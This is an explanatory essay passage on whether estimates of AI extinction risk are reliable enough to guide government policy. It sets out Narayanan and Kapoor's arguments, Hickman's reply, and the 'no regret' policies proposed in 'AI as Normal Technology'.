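Governments also have to justify their decisions to people who may not share their beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction cannot provide that justification. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid from the physics and frequency of smaller ones. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable records or theory, so they have to rely on judgement.

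Forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the risk ran from 0.25% to 12%. A policy worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 1% would be justified on the experts' median estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that track records can show whom to trust about very small risks. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and a rival who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The rival would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, because luck would affect both scores in nearly the same way. That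 is still far more forecasts than anyone could collect about AI disasters.

This argument has less force against dated forecasts of technology, because a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 is not a tiny risk and forecasters can build up a record on earlier milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can help governments if the milestones are clear and matter in the real world. They agreed with the forecasting site Metaculus's 96% forecast that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. But the question defined this as performance on graduate exams, from which they thought governments could learn very little.

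Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants a policy that restricts freedom, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, because they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Like the presumption of innocence, this is a rule about what to do when the evidence is weak, and it does not make a low estimate of the risk more accurate than a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk was so hard to estimate.

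Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, made a similar point in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replying that Narayanan and Kapoor had models of their own and had merely left out the numbers. Hickman asked how much they thought restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of estimates they thought government policies should suit. Hickman also recalled that Metaculus had put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 70% about two weeks before it happened, when some commentators were still ruling it out. That example shows the value of forecasting wars, which have many precedents, but it doesn't show the value of forecasting extinction.

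One of Hickman's examples shows, perhaps by accident, another advantage of numbers. In it, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. Those figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. If the person had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that a cyberattack would worry them, nobody could have caught the mistake.

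Narayanan and Kapoor developed their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025. They rejected cost-benefit analysis for AI risk because the effects of policies are uncertain too, and sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. They recommended policies that reduce uncertainty, such as research into how criminals actually use AI, and "no regret" policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as protecting whistleblowers and developing early warning systems. In May 2026 they published another essay on the subject, which sets out the downsides of extraordinary government intervention, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

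A government can adopt the "no regret" policies without settling the argument about probabilities, although each still costs money. But the Knight Institute essay also recommends promoting competition and the open release of AI models, and admits that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It advises governments to pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course. To judge whether the benefits are worth the risk, a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely such an AI is and whether there would be time to change course before one arrived.
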